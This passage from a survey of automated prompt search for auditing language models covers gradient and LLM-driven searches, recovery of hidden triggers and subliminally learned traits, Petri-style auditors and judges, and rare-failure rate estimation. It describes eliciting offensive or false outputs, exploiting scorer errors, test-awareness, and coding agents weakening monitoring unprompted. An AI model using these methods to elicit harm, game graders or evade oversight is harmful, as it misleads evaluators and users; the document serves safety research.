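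φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o|x)

The first term, φ, measures how well the pair fits the behaviour, for example whether the prompt is French and the output English. The second rewards outputs that the model would produce, and λ sets its weight. If p(o|x) is above one half, every token of o has a probability above one half given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the model will produce exactly o at temperature zero. In practice much lower values are often enough, and the program checks by running the model.

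ARCA swaps one token at a time, as AutoPrompt does, but estimates the effect of a swap differently. For a token in the output, the gradient of log p(o|x) captures how the token affects later tokens, but not how probable the token is given the preceding text. At the last position there are no later tokens, so this gradient is zero. ARCA computes the missing probability exactly, which takes one pass for the whole vocabulary, and uses the linear estimate only for the effect on later tokens. It also averages estimates made from several random tokens, because an estimate from the current token alone may be poor for tokens whose embeddings are far from it.

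Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on GPT-2 and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. In searches for a prompt that GPT-2 would complete with a given US senator's name, ARCA succeeded 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58%. ARCA's advantage was much greater when the output was not fixed in advance. In a search for harmless prompts with offensive completions, ARCA regularly found examples and AutoPrompt found none.

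The searches found derogatory completions about public figures, French words that the model continued in English, and factual errors. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, which is reasonable evidence of a mistaken association. It also completed "Russia USPS chairman" with Ed Markey, a senator from Massachusetts. Jones and colleagues list this as a factual error too, but the prompt has no correct answer, so an auditor can infer little from the completion about what the model has learned.

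The search also exploited errors in its scorer. When φ used a neural network to detect offensive text, ARCA returned inoffensive outputs that the network rated as offensive. Jones and colleagues replaced the network with a simpler score that rates each token separately and adds up the results. This score is harder to exploit, but it can't recognise an insult made up of harmless words.

Fixed targets have a similar weakness. If a researcher studying sycophancy searches for prompts that make the model produce the exact words "I made a mistake", a prompt that asks the model to repeat the sentence would score very well, though it has nothing to do with sycophancy. Jones and colleagues guard against the simplest version of this by forbidding the prompt and target from sharing any tokens. The search would also give no credit to a prompt that makes the model back down in different words. Describing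 the behaviour instead of fixing the string avoids this problem, provided that the scorer is hard to exploit.

### Fluency penalties

Searches over words tend to return gibberish. The best prompt that Shin and colleagues found for making RoBERTa classify film reviews was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", placed after the review. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that such prompts rely on tokens that are rare in the training data. Users are unlikely to type these prompts, and a researcher who reads them learns little about why they work.

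A fluency penalty makes the search prefer text that a language model considers probable. The search then maximises

f(x) + (λ/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where f is the original score, n is the number of tokens in the prompt, and λ sets how much fluency counts. Suppose a garbled prompt has f = 5 and an average log-probability of −9 per token, while a readable one has f = 4 and an average of −4. The garbled prompt wins when λ is 0.1, by 4.1 to 3.6. At 0.3 the readable one wins, by 2.8 to 2.3. As no single value of λ is correct, a method called Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) runs the search with many values and keeps the best prompt for each, so that researchers can see how much of the score they give up for readability.

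*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) is a set of 715 tasks for testing such methods. In 205 of them, the search has to find text that strongly activates a feature inside the model. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into parts, many of which respond to a recognisable word, topic or style. Readable text that activates a feature is a clue to what it represents. In another 500 tasks, the search has to change the model's prediction of a later word in a short story by writing a new sentence for the middle of the story. The remaining ten tasks use models with a hidden trigger. For example, some of these models give wrong answers to science questions whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase, and the search has to recover that phrase from the behaviour.

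Two of the stories show the method at its best and its worst. In one, a hiker reaches a summit, and the search has to make "injured" more likely than "triumphant". EPO produced "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which is close to what a person might have written. In the other, experts assess a politician's healthcare plan, and the target word is "rash". EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." This fits the medical meaning of the word. An auditor can learn from it that the model evidently connects both meanings with the same token, but the sentence has nothing to do with reckless policies.

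Graham and colleagues also describe how searches that change one token at a time get stuck. To get from "hot dog" to "ice cream", such a search must first try "ice dog" or "hot cream". If both score worse than "hot dog", the search stays at "hot dog", a local optimum, even when "ice cream" would score much higher. A fluency penalty can make this worse, because a half-finished change is often ungrammatical. The researchers therefore interrupt the search from time to time and have a language model rewrite the best prompts so far. In a second version, they keep the tokens that contribute most to the score and have another model fill in the text around them. Both versions achieved a better balance of score and fluency than EPO alone.

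Graham and colleagues measure fluency by cross-entropy, the negative average log-probability of the text. It had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings on a sample of outputs, but a very low value often means that the text repeats one word. They therefore accept only prompts whose cross-entropy is in the range typical of human writing, and still inspect the results by hand for meaningless shortcuts.

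### A search with a known answer

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) studied a rare case in which researchers know the best prompt. In subliminal learning, one model (the teacher) passes a trait to another (the student) through data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, researchers instruct the teacher to love cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers may come to prefer cats.

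Hu and colleagues tried to recover the teacher's instruction from the numbers alone. They searched for the prompt s that gives the lowest loss, meaning the average of −log p(y|x, s) over the teacher's responses y to the requests x. In expectation, this loss has two parts:

loss(s) = constant + average difference between the teacher's responses and those under s

The difference here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if two distributions are identical. The teacher's own prompt makes it zero, so no other prompt can do better on average. This gives the researchers a fixed standard for comparing searches. One of those they tested was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method from 2023 that closely resembles AutoPrompt. The target model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the results cover four animals:

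| Prompt | Loss on new data | How often the model then names the animal as its favourite | Prompts that name the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | 98% | – |
| None | 0.523 | 4% | – |
| GCG | 0.470 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| GCG with a fluency penalty | 0.517 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |

GCG closed nearly half the gap in loss between no prompt and the right one, but its prompts barely changed the model's favourite animal and never mentioned it. An auditor who watched only the loss would have thought the search was going well. Adding a fluency penalty removed almost all of the improvement, and the prompts were still nonsense.

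SALVE, the researchers' own method, first trains a continuous prompt of 128 vectors on the number sequences, placing it where the model's instructions normally go. It then prompts the model to repeat its instructions. The output is often generic, such as a statement that the model is a helpful assistant, so SALVE samples many sentences, measures the loss with each one as the actual prompt, and keeps the best four. It extends those by another sentence and repeats the process. For the cat data, it recovered a description of an enthusiastic assistant with a profound love of cats.

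This partly solves the problem that Khashabi and colleagues identified, because SALVE tests the words themselves and discards those that don't fit the data. Sampling complete prompts and keeping the best one also named the animal in 18 of 20 cases, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking the model and checking its answers. But the test was favourable, because a readable prompt had produced the data. SALVE was less reliable when Hu and colleagues gave the teacher its preference by altering its internal activity, which left no prompt to recover.

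The method could help developers check data before they train on it. SALVE sometimes identified the trait even when a student trained on the data did not acquire it. In those cases, training a student and watching for changes would have missed the trait.

### Missed prompts and missing weights

A search can miss even an obvious prompt that works better than the one it finds. For the relation between capitals and their countries, the model got 40% of the facts right with AutoPrompt's tokens and 74% with the plain phrase "is the capital of". In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, every method failed more than half the time when the target was an offensive phrase of three tokens. Some of those phrases may be impossible to produce at temperature zero with any prompt, so Jones and colleagues also reported success rates for only the phrases that at least one search had elicited. ARCA's rate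 on GPT-2 was then 58%, which means that a single run often missed even when a working prompt was known to exist.

A search can also find a sequence of tokens that no user could enter. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so when a user types the prompt, the model may receive different tokens from those the search tested. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a search that avoids this by accepting only prompts whose tokens stay the same when converted to text and back. The search looked for a 20-token system prompt that would bring back a trait in models fine-tuned to suppress it. It succeeded on Gemma and OLMo models but not on Qwen.

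The Qwen result would mean little without evidence that the search works, so the researchers also ran it on a comparison model with different fine-tuning. In four of six cases, the search raised the measured trait at least 0.10 higher on that model than on the original model. This makes the failure on Qwen somewhat more informative, but a search that passed this check in only four of six cases could easily have missed a prompt.

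Comparisons between algorithms are also less certain than they look, because each team adapts its rivals' methods to its own task and decides how long to run them. *TROPT* (2026) presents an open-source toolkit that puts more than 15 of these search algorithms into a common framework, so researchers can run them on the same model with the same score. This should make it easier to tell whether one algorithm is better than another or was just tuned more carefully.

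Searching with gradients requires the model's weights, even with better software. Jones and colleagues listed auditing through a text-only interface among the problems that ARCA left unsolved. To study a closed model, researchers can search for prompts on an open model and try them on the closed one, or they can have another language model propose changes to the prompt instead of using gradients.

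## Searching for prompts with another language model

A second language model can replace gradients in a search for prompts. Given a prompt and some examples where it failed, the model suggests a new wording. A program tries that wording on the target model and keeps it if the score rises. People can read the prompts found this way. But the second model's suggestions aren't calculated from the target's computations, as gradients are, so it may never produce a wording that works.

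### Criticising and editing a prompt

The practice of having a model criticise the prompt before changing it goes back to Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. Their method, ProTeGi, improves the instructions for classification tasks, such as deciding whether a public statement is false. Each round works as follows:

1. Run the current prompt on 64 labelled examples and collect the errors.
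2. Show a language model the prompt and a few of the errors, and ask what is wrong with the prompt.
3. Ask the model to edit the prompt to fix the problem it described.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of each edited prompt.
5. Test a random selection of the new prompts and keep the best four for the next round.

With four prompts in play and eight new versions of each, the program has 32 candidates to test. Testing them all equally would waste most of the queries on bad prompts. One of the rules that the researchers tried picks whichever candidate has the highest value of

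Q + c · √(log t / N)

where Q is the candidate's average score so far, N is the number of examples it has had, t is the number used in total, and c sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose c is 0.2 and the program has used 50 examples. A candidate that averages 0.70 over 40 examples gets 0.76, and one that averages 0.66 over 10 gets 0.79. The program tests the second one next, since ten examples are too few to rule it out.

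With GPT-3.5, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompt by an average of 15.3%. It improved by only 3.9% on a search that paraphrased prompts at random without any criticism, so most of the improvement came from trying many wordings and keeping the best. The figures are slightly inflated because they give the best score any final prompt achieved on the test examples.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also gives the criticising model the target's reasoning and any text the scorer produced, such as the error message from a program that failed to compile. A search that always edits the prompt with the best average score can get stuck, so GEPA instead chooses among prompts that are best on particular questions. Suppose prompt A succeeds on questions 1, 2 and 3, prompt B on questions 3 and 4, and prompt C only on question 1. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every question.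 A is among the best on three questions and B on two, so GEPA edits A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B has the lower average, but it may contain an instruction that helps with question 4.

Across six tasks, GEPA beat a common method of retraining the model's weights by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer runs. In one task, the model writes a second search query after reading a summary of the first one's results. GEPA expanded the one-line starting prompt into about a page of advice, such as to search for the wider region when the first result covers only a small parish. A researcher can treat each piece of advice as a hypothesis and test it by deleting the sentence and measuring accuracy again, which is much harder with the unrelated tokens that a gradient search produces.

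Developers mostly use these methods to make products work better, so the score is usually accuracy. With a different scorer, the same loop can search for prompts that cause failures, such as ones that make the target abandon correct answers.

In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), the second model runs the whole search. It examines the target's failures before writing any prompts, keeps a file of lessons about what helped, and chooses the final prompt using the full history instead of the top score. In one case it chose a prompt it had never validated, which scored 52.0% on the test, compared with 49.3% for the best validated prompt. The test had 150 questions, so the difference is four answers and could easily be chance.

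### Whether criticism works like a gradient

Pryzant and colleagues call the model's criticism a gradient in natural language, because it indicates how the prompt should change. If the comparison holds, a search that learns from wrong answers should end up with a worse prompt, just as a network trained on wrong labels learns to give wrong answers. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and puzzles about who is lying.

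Replacing the correct answers in the training data with wrong ones did not make the resulting prompts significantly worse on any of the three tasks. Leaving the answers out made them worse only on the liar puzzles. The search did not overfit. After ten passes through the same 30 questions, accuracy on those questions was about the same as after one pass. Asking the model to improve the prompt without showing it any data helped on two of the three tasks.

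Melcer and colleagues suggest that the criticism rarely captures anything about particular questions. It mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short enough to finish, which a model can produce whether or not the answers it was shown are right.

The evidence is weaker for searches that test new prompts on validation questions before accepting them, as ProTeGi and GEPA do. These searches had five runs per condition and a 12% chance of detecting a large effect, compared with 30 runs and a 79% chance for the simple searches. In an exploratory test on the arithmetic task, wrong answers in the validation set did lower accuracy. This makes sense because the validation scores determine which prompts are kept, however the model came up with them.

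On the liar puzzles, generating five new versions of the prompt at each step and keeping the best worked significantly better than accepting every new version unchecked, but generating one version and checking it did not. Most of the benefit of validation therefore seems to come from having more chances to find a good prompt, rather than from rejecting bad ones.

A search might do nearly as well without any criticism. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested this with a simple control. A model sees a few random examples of the task and writes a prompt, and a program keeps the prompt if it beats the best one so far on validation questions. On GPT-4.1-mini, the control matched GEPA's average accuracy over six tasks with fewer than half as many runs. GEPA was 6 points ahead on questions that require combining several documents, while the control was better at following precise instructions.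 The averages come from a single random seed, and when a short run of the control did badly on one task, Chen reported a much longer one, which favours the control. Even so, a study that credits criticism for a good prompt should include a similar comparison.

### Which edits help

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked at individual edits instead of whole searches. They took 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from DSPy, a popular optimisation toolkit, and compared the change in accuracy after edits that had some feature with the change after edits that lacked it. Four associations survived correction for the number of tests:

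| Type of task | Edit | Change in accuracy relative to other edits |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Adds general instructions such as "make sure to" | −10.3 points |
| Logic | Asks for brevity or simplicity | −8.3 points |
| Following a sequence of steps | Adds irrelevant or redundant information | −6.0 points |
| Following a sequence of steps | Encourages the model to monitor its reasoning | +6.2 points |

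Gong and Wen stress that these are correlations. Optimisers tend to add general instructions after a failure, so such an instruction may be a sign that the prompt was already performing poorly, not the cause. They adjusted for features of the earlier prompt, such as its length, but could not adjust for the history of the search. The arithmetic result comes mostly from one dataset, and average arithmetic accuracy started at 97%, which left little room for any edit to help.

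The finding about irrelevant information is even less certain. It depends on ratings by GPT-4o, which Gong and Wen check more crudely by counting words. On the same type of task, this check gave the opposite result: edits that lengthened the prompt were associated with accuracy 9.7 points higher.

Different prompts must also produce different scores, or the search has no basis for choosing between them. *p1* (2026) found that prompt optimisation depends on this variance, and that adding more questions can reduce it. For example, if one prompt helps with algebra and hurts with geometry, and another does the reverse, both will have the same average on a mixed test. In the study, searching on a small set of questions where the prompts differed most led to much better prompts on reasoning tasks, although nobody yet fully understands when success on such a subset carries over to the full set.

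### Training a model to write prompts

A rewriting loop starts again for every behaviour. Li and colleagues instead trained an investigator model that takes a behaviour as input and writes a prompt for it, so that one training run serves thousands of behaviours. Let q(x|y) be the probability that the investigator writes prompt x when the researchers want response y. Training aims to maximise

average of log p(y|x) + β₁ · H − β₂ · C

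The first term is the score from the target model. H is the entropy, the average of −log q(x|y). It is high when the investigator writes many different prompts for the same response. C is the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the target assigns to the prompt as a piece of text. Subtracting C favours fluent prompts, as the fluency penalties in gradient search do.

If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the three terms combine into the average of

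log [p(y|x) · p(x) / q(x|y)]

This is highest when q(x|y) is proportional to p(y|x) · p(x), and so, by Bayes' rule, equals the probability that prompt x came before response y. Given a response, a perfectly trained investigator would therefore write each prompt in proportion to how often it comes before that response in text generated by the target. In their main test, Li and colleagues set the weights to 0.6 and 0.1, which puts more weight on whether a prompt produces the response than on how likely the prompt is.

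Finding a prompt that produces a given response is harder than generating a response from a prompt, so the researchers began training with reversed data. They ran the target model on a million snippets of web text, recorded how it continued each one, and trained the investigator to predict the snippet from the continuation. At this stage, the investigator is not rewarded for finding prompts that work and learns only what kind of text tends to come before a given response.

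The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the score p(y|x). The investigator writes several prompts for each response, and the program compares them by this score. Training then makes the better prompt in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The investigator soon learns the trick of telling the target to repeat the phrase.

The last stage makes old tricks less rewarding. It uses a series of rounds based on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from 1956. In each round, DPO starts again from the reverse model with the reward

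log p(y|x) − λ · log q_old(x|y)

where q_old is a mixture of the investigators from earlier rounds. As an invented example, let λ be 0.5. A request to repeat the phrase has a log p(y|x) of −0.2, and the earlier investigators write it half the time, so its reward is 0.1. A new kind of prompt has a log p(y|x) of −1.0, but the earlier investigators write it only once in 10,000 attempts, so its reward is 3.6. The new prompt wins even though it works less well. In the actual experiment, the target phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic" first led to a request to repeat it. A later strategy was to write the start of a J. K. Rowling quotation that leads up to those words.

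Li and colleagues tested the investigators on 4,096 strings that the target had produced from known prompts, so they knew that a working prompt existed for each one. The scores are log-probabilities, and values closer to zero are better:

| Investigator | Average score | Best of several attempts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse model only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After preference training (round 1) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
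| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

Preference training improved the average score but cut the entropy by more than half. The combined model scored lower on average than the model with preference training alone, but did best when given several attempts, because varied attempts are less likely to all fail.

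Behaviours such as hallucination have no fixed wording, so Li and colleagues described them instead. They took wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and looked for prompts that would make the target model support them. One wrong answer was that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls. The investigator model first writes a response that would fit the description, then a prompt that would lead to that response. Writing the prompt directly from the description worked much worse. A second set of descriptions came from a psychiatric manual and covered what they call aberrant behaviours, such as repetitive actions to suppress intrusive thoughts.

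With 25 attempts per behaviour, the reverse model alone succeeded on 81.7% of the false claims, and the full method on 85.2%. On the aberrant behaviours, the rates were 75.5% and 80.7%. Most of the success therefore came before any training on the score. But the 25 attempts are themselves a small search. If all the false claims were equally hard to elicit, success rates of 6.6% and 7.4% per attempt would be enough to reach 81.7% and 85.2%.

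Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was both the target and the judge in these tests, so if it misunderstands a claim, it may do so in both roles. In one published example, the investigator elicited the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires by writing a frightened first-person account of being bitten. The target continued the account and described an enzyme in the vampire's saliva. The response supports the claim, which is all the scorer required, but most readers would call it fiction. The 85.2% may therefore include cases in which the target was continuing a story and made no factual error.

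### Auditors that follow instructions

A capable model can also act as an investigator without special training if researchers tell it what to look for. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, talks to the target, and another, the judge, scores the transcript. Anthropic suggests testing, for example, whether a model will knowingly endorse a user's bad idea when the user claims expertise.

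To study this, a researcher would write a seed instruction that briefly describes the scenario and the strategy. The researcher might ask the auditor to play an experienced engineer who proposes a flawed bridge design and becomes impatient with objections. The auditor makes up the details, writes the target's system prompt and sends the first message. It reads each reply before choosing its next message. It also invents any tools the target needs, such as an email account, and writes the results they return. The judge picks out relevant quotations from the transcript, summarises it, and scores it on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. The auditor adapts to the target but receives no score while it works, so Petri falls between the prompt-based and optimisation-based approaches.

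The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. This helps it find failures but makes their rate hard to interpret, because a conversation with five restarts has six chances to produce a failure. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) therefore disabled this feature, so that each audit produced a single conversation of at most 30 auditor turns.

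Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores are rarely useful. Many of the original 111 seeds were not written to elicit the behaviour being scored, so the average for that behaviour depends on the mix of seeds. Comparisons between models are more informative, but the auditor adapts to each target, so two models never receive quite the same prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) avoids this problem by separating the search from the measurement. An auditor searched for prompts that elicited an undesired trait from several fine-tuned models, and the researchers pooled the 50 highest-scoring prompts from each. They then ran every model on the whole pool. The pool still favours the original model without fine-tuning because it includes no prompts from a search on that model, which might have found some that the other searches missed.

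Researchers can also use Petri just to find leads. In *AuditBench* (2026), an auditor ran 106 seeds three times on each target, which gave about 318 transcripts. Another agent received the 50 highest-scoring transcripts to work out what was unusual about the target. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic has linked Petri to Bloom, a separate open-source tool for assessing specific behaviours in more detail.

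Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs develops the current version, *Inspect Petri*, with a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### What people still write

When Anthropic released Petri, the company said that current models were not particularly good at inventing strategies from scratch, and that the tool worked best with specific instructions. People also had to rewrite the auditor's instructions many times. Early versions asked leading questions. For example, when testing whether a target would report wrongdoing unprompted, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities should know, so a target that then reported the matter was following a hint.

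According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the researchers develop seeds by collecting ideas, writing drafts, and trying them on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily. They then read the transcripts and revise the seeds. A finished seed is therefore already the result of a manual search for scenarios that bring out the behaviour.

The same release included changes meant to make targets less likely to recognise that they were being tested. The researchers rewrote seeds to include specific names and places and to make opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. They also added a classifier that flags implausible messages for the auditor to rewrite. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own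 initiative. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that some targets had missed the better-hidden opportunities, so a lower score did not always mean better behaviour.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) concludes that results can also be sensitive to the material researchers give the auditor. The study gave some auditors only Petri's standard instructions and a description of the task, and others a real codebase to draw on. It then compared the judge's scores for three behaviours, including a form of sycophancy in which a coding agent supports a bad change under pressure from the user.

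Rewriting loops also depend on human choices. People supply the starting prompt, the questions with their correct answers, and the instructions for the editing model. *TextResNet* (2026) instructs the editing model to look for patterns across failures, to put the most critical rules at the end of the prompt, and to make the new prompt stricter than the old one. If the resulting prompts are strict, that is partly because a person asked for strictness, so they are weak evidence that the target responds best to strict prompts. For the trained investigators, Li and colleagues had to choose the text for the reverse model, the weights in the objective and the behaviours to elicit.

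### When the judge is wrong

Judging models make systematic mistakes. In Petri's first large test, Anthropic used five models from three companies as both auditors and judges, in all 25 combinations, and found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family. Averaging over judges reduces this bias, which matters because the test ranked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the two best models. Anthropic also noticed that judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned, contrary to the scoring instructions, apparently because it contained something else worth flagging. Adding other categories, such as "disappointing behavior", seemed to help. These observations are informal and include no error rate. Anthropic advises researchers to check the judge against a small set of transcripts they have read themselves.

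Even a small judge error rate matters when a method makes many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of innocent responses, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of 25 innocent responses is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. A method with 25 attempts per behaviour would then seem to elicit about 40% of the behaviours from a target that showed none of them. Long conversations have a similar problem if the judge scores the worst moment, as it does in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), because every extra turn gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

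An investigator trained on a judge's scores can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as ARCA exploited those of the network that rated offensive text. One protection is to score the final responses with something other than the judge that guided the search. *Inoculation Adapters* did this when it reran its pooled prompts.

Melcer and colleagues traced one such error through a whole search. In some of their experiments on the liar puzzles, a critic model graded the answers without seeing the solutions. In one puzzle, the target had answered "unknown" for all three characters. The critic labelled all three as truthful, but the puzzle left one of them undetermined. The editing model inferred that these puzzles always have definite answers and added an emphatic rule against accepting "unknown" too early. The rule is false, but it raised accuracy on the real test because "unknown" is rarely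 the right answer there and the target had been overusing it. Searches that used the true solutions usually produced a milder and more accurate instruction, which the target often failed to follow. Scoring the final prompt against correct answers did not reveal the mistake, but a test set with more undetermined puzzles probably would have.

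## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know both whether a search can produce a failure and how many users will run into it. The simplest way to estimate the second is to run the model on a random sample of users' prompts and count the failures. If there are none, the bound worked out earlier for 520 clean prompts generalises to any number of prompts n. If the true failure rate is R, the chance of n clean responses is (1 − R)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−Rn) for small R and falls to 5% when Rn is about 3. A test of n prompts with no failures therefore rules out failure rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence.

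If the scorer finds no failures in 10,000 test prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. This upper bound assumes that researchers draw the test prompts independently and from the same distribution as real prompts, and that the scorer misses nothing. Ten thousand prompts made by putting different names into 50 templates may be little better than 50 independent tests. If the scorer catches only 60% of real cases, the bound rises to 5 in 10,000.

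The choice of distribution can matter more than the sample size. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports how often coding agents weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. Severe cases occurred in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from the SWE-chat collection, but in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. If there were no cases in the Transluce sessions, the 3/n upper bound on the rate there is about 0.08%. A developer who applied that bound to SWE-chat users would underestimate the rate by a factor of more than 20.

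Measuring a rate takes more prompts than bounding it. With k observed cases of a rare behaviour, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 cases. If the behaviour occurs once per million prompts, observing that many cases takes about 100 million prompts.

### Why a successful search gives no rate

Let p(x) be the probability that a user's message is x, and let r(x) be the elicitation probability of x, the chance that one response to x shows the behaviour. The overall rate is

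R = Σ p(x) · r(x)

A search looks for a prompt with a high r(x) and gives no information about p(x), so its success can't be converted into a rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimisation can find cases too rare to ever come up in use, and can miss behaviours by searching the wrong kind of input.

The success rate of a search's prompts depends on the search as well as the model. *BLOOM-WILT* combines an auditor that revises its strategy between rounds with a way of sampling the target's responses that brings out the behaviour sooner. On one harmful behaviour, this raised Qwen3.5-4B's average score from 51% to 100%. It also overturned the earlier safety ranking of the models tested, although the models had not changed.

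### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses a search's ability to find cases without giving up the rate. Researchers draw prompts from a distribution q that favours the behaviour, then weight each case by p(x)/q(x):

R = average of r(x) over x from p = average of r(x) · p(x)/q(x) over x from q

If q produces a prompt 5,000 times as often as users do, an occurrence of the behaviour on that prompt counts as 1/5,000 of an occurrence. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every user prompt that can trigger the behaviour.

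As an invented example, let one message in 10,000 cite a made-up source, and let the model give up a correct answer in response to half of these messages and no others. The true rate is 5 in 100,000, so a plain sample of 1,000 messages would contain no cases about 95% of the time. Now let q produce made-up sources half the time, which gives them a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A sample of 1,000 from q contains about 250 cases, and the estimate is

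250 · 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005

This is correct, with a standard error of about 5% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need more than 6 million messages for the same precision.

The method fails when q rarely produces some of the inputs that cause the behaviour. Suppose one message in 1,000 threatens to complain, and the model also gives in to a fifth of those. The true rate is then 25 in 100,000. The researchers don't know about the threats, and their q produces one only once in 100,000 draws, so each threat has a weight of 0.001/0.00001 = 100. In 499 out of 500 samples of 1,000 draws, no threat succeeds, and the estimate stays near 5 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining sample, one success adds 100/1,000 = 0.1, and the estimate is about 400 times too high. The average over many samples is still right, but almost every individual estimate is far too low, and the 250 consistent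 cases in the sample give no sign of the error.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a partial remedy, mixing some draws from p into q. If a tenth of the draws come from p, no weight can exceed 10. In the example, the occasional overestimate shrinks from 400 to about 37 times the truth, but about 98% of samples still contain no successful threat. Mixing limits the error from large weights but does little to find a weakness the researchers have overlooked.

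### Search against extrapolation

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling in a setting where they could check the answers. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial distributions of prompts, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words. Each token was drawn independently, so they could compute the probability of a prompt, p(x), exactly. The behaviour they studied was the model producing one particular token next at temperature zero.

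"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares estimation methods against probabilities measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution. The 256 target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to be of much use. The measured probabilities are least certain at the bottom of the range, because a token with probability one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

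Two of the methods used importance sampling. The simpler one makes a token more likely at a given position if the gradient suggests that it raises the target's logit, the raw number from which the model computes a token's probability. It still draws every token independently, so it can't favour a combination of tokens that works only together. The other method uses

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M(x)/T)

where M(x) is the target's logit and T sets how strongly q favours high logits. It takes a random walk through possible prompts. At each step it proposes a one-token change, using gradients much as greedy coordinate gradient does, and accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to q(x).

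The remaining two methods do not search for prompts that produce the target token. One takes the final internal vectors that the model computes for n random prompts and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real vectors yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The other method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit, then uses the curve to calculate the probability that the gap falls to zero or below.

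Wu and Hilton scored an estimate R̂ of a true probability R by

R/R̂ − ln(R/R̂) − 1

The penalty depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so an error by a given factor counts the same at one in a billion as at one in 100,000. Underestimates get a larger penalty than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Both importance sampling methods did better than combining the parts of vectors, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same constant for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, treating tokens independently worked better on the smaller models and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

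The comparison makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in a real audit. Many raw estimates were zero, for which the score is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. They excluded the token being scored from the fit, but an auditor would have no true probabilities to fit a curve to. One-token behaviours are also far simpler than sycophancy, although Wu and Hilton point out that another model could classify a long response with one word, which could serve as the token.

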